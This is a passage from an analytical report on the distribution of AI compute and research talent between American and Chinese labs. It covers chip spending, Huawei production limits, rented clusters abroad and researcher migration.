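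The figures for Anthropic's actual spending are more reliable. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

OpenAI is still a very large buyer. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and it has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade.

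Anthropic has also begun to lease chips and buildings directly, without a cloud company in between, which makes ownership even harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by Apollo, a private investment firm, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the investors' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Other companies own the five data centres (1.43 gigawatts in total) that a firm called Fluidstack is renting on Anthropic's behalf, and Google has partly guaranteed Fluidstack's rent.

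This explains how Anthropic could spend only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 while holding $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price, 15 gigawatts would cost about $570 billion to build, and nearly all of that money would have to come from other companies.

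Most American compute comes from the hyperscalers. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, some of it for leases and power contracts that will supply compute only later. By October their plans had grown, and Fortune's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta added up to as much as $740 billion. Epoch AI projected in June that in the third quarter the hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake the cash their businesses bring in, so further growth on this scale will depend increasingly on borrowing.

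The spending is already producing chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much compute as in the previous quarter. That quarter's shipments exceeded all the compute OpenAI had nine months earlier.

### How concentrated it is

American frontier compute is concentrated in a few labs, but none dominates. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the five labs' total, DeepMind 26% and Anthropic 19%. Ownership is more uneven, since Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

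The five labs' share of the world total has been rising. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which would put it at about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. The labs then had about 1.5 million, or 22%. A year later they had 31% of the 20 million sold. The 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are weak, and Epoch AI calls its assumption about DeepMind "a fairly unprincipled guess". But the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, for which the evidence is better, also rose, from 12% to 18%.

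OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the five labs' compute rose from 41% to 48% during 2025, and it has probably kept rising. Outside forecasts from early 2026 predicted that each would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI thinks this would mean about four times as many H100e as a year before, or roughly 7 million for OpenAI and 5 million for Anthropic. If sales of new compute grew 2.5-fold, as they have recently, the world would have a little over 50 million H100e, and the two labs' projected share of the world's compute would have risen from 15% to about 22%. Nobody has yet published lab-level medians for late 2026.

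The two labs can't keep gaining share indefinitely. In an illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Long before then, they would be competing for nearly every new chip and could grow only about as fast as chip production.

The US government's share of this compute must be small, although Epoch AI doesn't estimate it. All the large owners that Epoch AI names are companies. The hyperscalers own 71% of the world total, Chinese companies about 5% and SpaceX 3%. The remaining fifth or so includes any federal chips, along with those of CoreWeave, other cloud companies, universities and nearly every other owner in the world.

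A national AI project would therefore have to get its chips from companies, mostly ones other than the labs. If the US government took over OpenAI, it would acquire the researchers, the models and many contracts to rent chips. Microsoft, Oracle and the other companies that rent chips to OpenAI would still own them, so the government would have to keep paying rent, buy the chips or find a legal way to take them.

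## Dividing Chinese compute among the labs

Chinese labs disclose much less about their chips than OpenAI does, so there are no medians for them like those for the five American labs. The evidence is spending plans, company accounts, a leaked transcript, satellite pictures and press reports about rented clusters. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. This roughly fits the counts for the end of 2025, when OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and China had about 1.8 million within its borders. Including the chips they rent abroad, Chinese companies had more than 1.5 times as much compute as OpenAI.

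Dozens of Chinese developers share that compute. For the eight best known, the evidence is as follows.

| Lab | Best public evidence | Rough size | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Capital budget and reported clusters abroad | Probably several hundred thousand H100e | Fair on spending, weak on chips |
| Alibaba | Spending plans and a reported rental in Johor | No figure | Weak |
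| Tencent | Planned Nvidia spending for 2027 | No total, but the planned spending would buy about 150,000 H100e | Weak |
| Baidu | Reports that it uses Nvidia's, Huawei's and its own chips | No figure | Very weak |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's remarks to investors | 8,000 to 12,000 H100e of Huawei chips, plus an unknown number from Nvidia | Fair |
| Moonshot AI | Reports of rentals | No figure | Weak |
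| Z.ai | Company accounts | Research spending worth about 16,000 H100s for a year | Good on spending |
| MiniMax | Company accounts | Research spending worth about 11,000 H100s for a year | Good on spending |

### The companies that own data centres

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, plans to spend more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, attributes the figure to two people familiar with the plan, who put the earlier budget at 160 billion yuan. On average, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend about six times as much as ByteDance.

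How much computing power ByteDance's $30 billion budget buys depends heavily on who makes the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a new AI data centre costs $38 billion a gigawatt, so the budget would pay for about 790 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a campus of Huawei chips that supplies about 480 H100e per megawatt, and its *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a Malaysian campus of Nvidia chips that supplies about 1,230. At those rates, ByteDance could buy about 380,000 H100e from Huawei or 970,000 from Nvidia. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the money will pay for equipment that arrives after 2026.

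ByteDance also rents chips abroad, most importantly from Oracle in Johor. SemiAnalysis has called ByteDance Oracle's largest customer and expected their biggest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or roughly 600,000 H100e, by the summer of 2026. The Nusajaya campus in Johor had 584,000 H100e by October, up from 282,000 in January. It may be the ByteDance cluster, but Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that an Oracle site just across the water in Indonesia has 84,000 H100e, but it does not name the user either.

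Another of ByteDance's suppliers, Aolani Cloud, is better documented. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with the Southeast Asian firm to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. They would supply about 83,000 H100e and cost more than $2.5 billion (The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*). This was still a plan, and Aolani told the newspaper it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia (Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). The Malaysian cluster would be about 110 times the size at which the November rule on remote access requires a licence.

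Alibaba and Tencent have disclosed plans but not how many chips they hold. Alibaba has a long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower it. The New York Times has reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report. At the same price per H100e as ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, that would buy about 150,000 H100e. Alibaba had planned to spend even more on Nvidia hardware overseas.

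All three companies are revising these budgets because of the November rule, which Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said "sets everyone back in China". Tencent may move as much as half of its Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers. Huawei is already the largest of them, and Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs, may gain too. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. But AsiaOne also reports that Chinese factories can't meet the demand, and that Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment will probably slow. The rule therefore seems likely to reduce how much compute these companies have, as well as change where they get it.

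Baidu is the hardest of the four to assess. It develops its own AI chips and has used Nvidia's, and Huawei has sent engineers to help it move software onto Ascend processors. None of this shows how many chips Baidu has, so no figure can be given for its compute.

### The labs that mostly rent

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours in a private discussion, and a transcript leaked. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. His frustration suggests that the discussion took place, though it doesn't confirm every number in the transcript. A founder trying to impress investors would have little reason to understate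 how many chips he had.

The allocation comes to about 8,000 H100e if the chips are from Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series and about 12,000 if they are the older 910C. Either figure is less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, which it used to train its earlier models, but the current number is unknown.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that users of DeepSeek's paid services generate 3 to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, including both the text the model reads and the text it writes. It also estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips, after allowing for breakdowns and uneven demand, could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to the smaller V4 Flash. The chips could therefore probably serve DeepSeek's paying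 customers.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, is short of compute, but nobody outside the company seems to know how much it has. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). That month it was seeking more Blackwell chips for its next model, K4, which is planned to be much larger, according to Chen (2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). By November it was trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, Hess reports (2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

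Moonshot seems to have relied heavily on chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing K3. People familiar with the company told Reuters that without overseas compute, the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). If that interval depends mainly on compute, at least half of Moonshot's development compute must be abroad. But Moonshot would benefit if Washington relaxed the rule, so its insiders have a reason to stress the damage.

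Moonshot may have rented banned chips inside China as well. Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips there, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would supply only about 600 H100e, so the documents matter more for enforcing the export controls than for estimating Moonshot's compute.

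Z.ai and MiniMax publish accounts, so their spending is the best documented of the eight labs. Z.ai's $216 million of research computing would rent about 16,000 H100s for a year at the $1.50 an hour that large customers were paying in 2025, and MiniMax's $141 million would rent about 11,000. Either company would have had more chips in use at once if it spent the money in less than a year, and Chinese rental prices may differ. The figures also leave out the chips that serve users. Z.ai's research spending was only about 4% of OpenAI's in 2024.

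Z.ai's latest delay is weaker evidence about its compute. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that a lab adjusts in training), in November 2026. The Business Times reports that the delay is partly due to American labs' increasingly effective measures against distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). The remote-access rule could push the release into 2027.

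### Which work runs on which chips

Chinese labs mostly use Nvidia chips for the heaviest training and use domestic chips more often to serve users. One source for this is *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), which covers vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. A lab has to describe the skills it needs, so its advertisements reveal which hardware its engineers work with. ByteDance wanted someone to speed up inference with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and someone with experience of Huawei Ascend and Cambricon chips.

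Wu and colleagues conclude that the labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for pre-training their large models. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Domestic chips are more common in post-training, the later stage that refines the model's behaviour. The job advertisements also show that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot are beginning to build their own data centres. But advertisements can't show how many chips a lab has, and the study found nothing about foreign cloud rental.

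This division of work makes sense given what each chip does well. Cunningham compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300:

- For memory capacity and speed, about two Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip.
- For raw arithmetic and for inference, it takes three to five.
- For training a frontier model, it takes eight to ten.

Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's in memory speed, which matters most for inference. Training requires more arithmetic, and one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Liang's ratio of four to one is therefore reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training.

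The same comparison suggests that H100e counts overstate how much training Chinese labs can do with domestic chips. A GB300 is worth about five Ascend 950DTs by rated speed. If it takes eight to ten 950DTs to match a GB300 in training, each H100e of these Huawei chips does about half to three-fifths as much training as an H100e of Nvidia's.

### Claims of training on Huawei chips

Several Chinese developers have reported training models on domestic chips, but such claims were rare until recently. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

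According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

The claims about DeepSeek's V4, which it previewed in April 2026, are harder to judge. DeepSeek said that it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training, but neither said which stage. By Cunningham's estimates, 16,000 chips would need about five months for a pre-training run the size of Kimi K3's, so DeepSeek's fleet could complete such a run if it did nothing else. But DeepSeek also uses the fleet to serve customers, so it more likely used Huawei chips for post-training, much of which consists of running a trained model repeatedly, and Nvidia chips for pre-training.

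Z.ai says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips. The model has only 16 billion parameters, probably between a tenth and a hundredth as many as Z.ai's largest models, which makes the claim easier to believe but also less informative.

The strongest case comes from outside the usual list of AI labs. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says that it trained LongCat 2.0, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham checked whether this was technically plausible. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only a small part of it works on each token, on average about 48 billion parameters. The usual approximation for training compute is:

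FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meituan reported more than 35 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meituan also said that each accelerator had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series and suggests the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar. A 910B is rated at 376 trillion operations a second. If training achieves 30% of that, as Huawei reported for one of its own models, it would take about a million chip-days. If the cluster makes progress only about 60% of the time, the total rises to 1.7 million chip-days, or about 34 days on 50,000 chips.

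This fits Meituan's account, although outsiders can't confirm that the run went as smoothly as the company says. The claim is credible, and it shows that China can complete a large pre-training run without Nvidia chips. But LongCat is less capable than the leading models, and Kimi K3 probably took more than twice as much compute to train.

### How a Huawei chip gets made

A Huawei chip that a lab can use requires a processor, memory, a package that joins them, and software. A shortage of any one limits output.

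The processor consists of one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million of these dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls. They expected that stock to run out by mid-2026. They thought SMIC would have enough advanced capacity by then to replace it, because a small share of that capacity could supply more than a million dies a year.

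SMIC's yield, the fraction of dies that work, was reportedly below 50% in 2025, compared with about 90% at TSMC. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. The November rule narrows the ways foreign factories can accept orders from Chinese designers, as Morrison Foerster explains, and Reuters reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders. This may put more pressure on SMIC, because designers who lose access to TSMC will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity.

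Memory is scarcer. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each a pile of memory dies. Chinese buyers accumulated about 13 million foreign stacks before the controls took effect at the end of 2024, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung sold them 7 million in the month between the US announcement of the controls and the date they took effect. The main domestic supplier, CXMT, was only beginning to make HBM at the start of 2026.

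Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR, a chip that probably uses cheaper and slower memory of the kind found in phones and laptops. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C. Huawei intends it for the first step of inference, in which the model processes the user's request, because this step depends less on memory speed than writing the reply does.

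Packaging is one of China's stronger areas, since foreign chip companies have paid Chinese firms to do it for decades. But it will become harder. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the 950 and the 970, which is due in late 2028, while SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and a packaging failure wastes every part inside.

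Finally, engineers need software to make the chip work efficiently. Huawei's version, CANN, is more than a decade younger than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. CANN could improve quickly as the controls push more Chinese labs onto Ascend chips, because the labs will find faults that Huawei can fix, much as Nvidia has done with its own customers.

### What Huawei can supply

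Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. Applying its conversion rates to each group of chips gives the H100e figures below, which add up to within about 2% of its published total of 880,000.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
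| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Epoch AI calls its figures for smuggled memory speculative, but its total for Huawei matches the 1.5 million chips that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year equal 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is less than 4% of that, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimates. The comparison leaves out Google's TPUs and other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, which shipped about 142,000 accelerators in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped more than twice as much compute in TPUs as Huawei will produce all year.

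More than a third of Huawei's 2026 output depends on the 910Cs, and the foreign memory for them should run out this year. For later years, Epoch AI therefore calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together give it a lead of nearly 200 to 1 in computing power. By 2028 CXMT should be making far more HBM, which would cut Nvidia's lead in memory to 11 to 1. But Nvidia's newer chips would then have about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its overall lead would still be about 100 to 1. Huawei would produce roughly a million H100e that year and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

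This forecast may be too low for Huawei because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which provide over 40% of Huawei's compute in 2026. Adding the same number of these chips in 2028 would raise Huawei's share from about 1% to about 1.4%. Even under Epoch AI's much more extreme assumption, that Huawei would smuggle ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, its share would be only about 11%. The gap is smaller when measured by total memory speed, which is a better guide to inference than arithmetic speed. By that measure, Huawei's share would rise from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

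The outlook for 2030 depends on how fast Chinese memory factories grow. If China processed 2 million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. Epoch AI considers this optimistic, and even that total would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. Huawei also plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips, which are smaller and cooler, and doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

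These forecasts assume that the controls on memory and chipmaking machines stay in place. If the United States relaxed them, as China has asked it to do for HBM, Huawei's output could grow much faster, because in 2025 SMIC could already make more processors than Huawei had memory for.

### One Huawei campus

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia shows how much compute a large site with Chinese chips can supply. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 81,000 H100e, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. It uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, between about 107,000 and 213,000 chips in total depending on the mix. Amazon's Project Rainier campus already had nearly six times as much compute at the end of 2025.

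Much of the evidence comes from satellite images, in which analysts looked for finished buildings, cooling towers and the coloured blur of spinning fans. They concluded that the first building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. A fourth should raise the total to 104,000 H100e around the end of December.

The next building, due in early 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill 76% of it, the reported occupancy rate for the area, with Ascend 950DTs. At about half an H100e each, those 76,000 chips would add about 37,000 H100e and bring the campus to 141,000. That is less than a tenth of what Epoch AI expects at Colossus 2 in Tennessee by early 2027.

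It is unclear who uses the Horinger chips. DeepSeek has advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, but the region has many data centres, so the advertisement is not evidence that it uses the Horinger chips.

### Linking many weak chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system is rated at about 290 H100e and the Nvidia system at about 180, although each Nvidia chip is far faster. Huawei plans to ship a system this year with up to 8,192 chips from the 950 series, or about 4,100 H100e.

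This approach suits mixture-of-experts models, which most large Chinese labs now build. A lab can spread the parts of such a model over many chips, so each chip needs less memory. The messages between chips are frequent but small, which makes slower links less of a problem. Cunningham also estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, so serving users on more and weaker chips need not use more electricity. The older 910C uses about three times as much per token.

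Communication between chips is a weakness of the largest systems that chip counts don't show. In the 384-chip system, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei can't build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it arranges the 8,192-chip system in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in all. Data crossing between pods passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can put data into the network but hasn't published how fast distant chips can communicate, so outsiders can't tell how well the system would train a large model.

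For a single model, linking chips probably narrows the gap. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a pre-training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, though breakdowns and inefficiency could stretch this to 146 days. The same number of GB300s might take five days. Because experiments take far more compute than the final run, a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips for much of a year. Huawei's 320,000 950DTs from 2026 would be enough for three to six such programmes if no chips were used to serve users.

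Connecting chips into large systems doesn't increase the supply, so each large system that one Chinese lab gets leaves fewer chips for the others. American labs can train bigger models while serving many more users. A Chinese national project could ease the competition for chips among the country's labs by giving one of them priority.

A project that pooled the chips would have trouble using them all together, however. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head and Nvidia have different software, number formats and connections, and Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model across several makes. The project would probably have to train on its largest uniform clusters and use the rest for experiments and inference.

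## Counting researchers and where they work

A national project would also need researchers who can use the chips. Analysts count them using the author lists of research conferences, the author lists of the papers in which labs describe their models, and employment records. The choice of source greatly affects the count, because some researchers at frontier labs publish very little and many people with AI in their job description do no research.

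Deciding which country a researcher belongs to is just as awkward. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. He counts as Chinese in every year if researchers are sorted by origin, but as American in 2019 and Chinese now if they are sorted by workplace. Few records show where people were born, so most studies treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin, which misclassifies anyone who went abroad for that degree.

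### Authors at one conference

The best-known counts are based on authors at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepts about a fifth to a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared the 2022 conference with the 2019 one. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the shares by workplace for both years. The Economist made a count for the 2025 conference, which City AM reports in *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

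| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Working or studying in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working or studying in the United States | 59% | 42% | Not given |
| Of those with a first degree in China, share still there | 37% | At most 60% | Nearly 70% |

The 60% figure (28 ÷ 47) is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone working in China in 2022 had also taken a first degree there. City AM describes the 2025 share as more than double the 2019 share, which doesn't quite match Sheehan and Zhuang's 37%, but the share clearly rose.

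Most of the fall in America's share between 2019 and 2022 appears to come from researchers who were from neither China nor the United States. Those working in America fell from about 25% of all authors to 11%, while Americans slipped from about 18% to 16%. Nearly all of India's top researchers, for example, worked abroad in 2019, but a fifth had stayed at home by 2022. Chinese researchers kept coming, at least up to 2022. People with a first degree from China made up 27% of the researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which comes to 16% of all authors in both years. The 2019 sample had only 675 people, so differences of a few points may be noise.

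Counting NeurIPS authors probably understates how many researchers work at the American frontier labs. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details such as parameter counts for several of their largest models, and a lab that withholds these is unlikely to encourage its staff to publish their best ideas. Chinese labs are more open. For example, a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS 2025.

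### Whether Chinese researchers leave America

Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions and looked up where they were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The share who remained is close to an earlier finding by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that through 2018 nine in ten Chinese nationals with American AI doctorates stayed in the United States for at least five years.

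This is good evidence about researchers who had already reached America by 2019. It doesn't cover those who chose not to come, and the change has been among them. Even a few departures can matter, since Yang was one of the ten who left.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Counts of conference authors include many people who have never worked on a large model. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, April 2025) avoids that problem by tracing the careers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution adds the papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 authors.

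Of DeepSeek's 356 authors, 271 have known affiliations, and 145 of those (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on the other 85, the true share could be anywhere between 41% and 65%, so probably, though not certainly, more than half of DeepSeek's authors never left China to study or work. Only ten of the 31 people who signed all seven papers had wholly Chinese careers, so foreign experience seems to be more common at the core of the company than among its staff as a whole. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are the most cited.

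Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. DeepSeek's author lists are weak evidence for this, because nearly everyone on them has worked with a company in China. A Tsinghua graduate who took a doctorate at Stanford and joined Google would not appear. Sheehan and Zhuang provide better evidence because they started with researchers in America and tracked where they went. They found that a tenth had gone to China in six years. The DeepSeek study does show that a lab can get close to the frontier with a staff that mostly trained in China, and US visa policy can do little to prevent that.

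### Totals for whole countries

National totals vary even more than the conference shares. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* gives 30,000 active researchers.

The rankings also conflict. City AM, citing the research-data company Digital Science, reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, while Stanford HAI says that America has more AI talent than any other country. Stanford HAI counts developers as well as researchers, which would favour a country with a large software industry.

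The most relevant figure for deciding whether a national project would be reactive is how many capable people work at the labs it would draw on. China does lead in the supply of new graduates, but a project that merged existing labs would not train anyone, so it would make little sense as a response to that lead.

### Staff, pay and movement at the labs

Labs seldom say how many researchers they employ. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, from an anonymous news site, puts Anthropic at roughly 5,000 staff in mid-2026. The Information had reported 300 in late 2023, when OpenAI had 770. These totals include salespeople and lawyers. In China, zhangxinyue gives 992 researchers for Tencent and 633 for Alibaba. DeepSeek's 356 authors each signed at least one paper, so they may not all have worked there at the same time. These figures are too different in kind to rank the labs by research staff.

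Job advertisements are a better way to compare whom the labs want to hire. Wu and colleagues found that American labs asked for 5.5 years of experience on average and Chinese labs for 1.6. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 years when advertisements that state no figure are excluded, so those advertisements account for part of the gap. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese labs' engineering vacancies are for campus recruits, and ByteDance has a programme called Top Seed for students and new graduates. Young staff are cheaper and may learn faster, but fewer of them have seen a large training run fail.

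The best public evidence on pay comes from the salaries that American employers state when they sponsor foreign workers. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC*, a commercial compilation, lists 498 of these positions at Anthropic in San Francisco, with a median salary of $300,000 and a maximum of $690,000. The median is about $188,000 in New York and $210,000 in Seattle. These figures exclude company shares, which can be worth far more than salary at a firm growing this fast.

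*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to track AI workers' moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of firms that hired the most took 55.8% of the AI workers who changed firms in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet the leading group was less stable than in other kinds of work. In the American network, about 73% of the most central firms kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the network of workers outside AI.

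The study's definition of an AI job is broad enough to put Walmart and General Motors among the ten most central American firms. The data also leave out China and end in 2022, before most of today's competition for researchers. Still, the study suggests that a lead in staff is easier to lose than a lead in data centres. A rival can hire away a team in a few weeks, but a gigawatt of capacity takes years to build.

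### Visas, screening and exit permits

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. A year earlier, the inflow was therefore still about 55% of its 2017 level. Such a sudden drop may partly reflect slow updating of the records. Fortune (2026) notes that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

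American policy has given Chinese researchers reasons to stay away. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing student visas since 2018, talk of banning Chinese students altogether, and indictments of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

The Trump administration then put a $100,000 fee on visas for skilled foreign workers. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes a business professor who expected the fee to hurt American innovation. The fee is a third of Anthropic's median sponsored salary in San Francisco. A frontier lab can pay that for someone it badly wants, but the universities and small companies where many future lab researchers start often can't.

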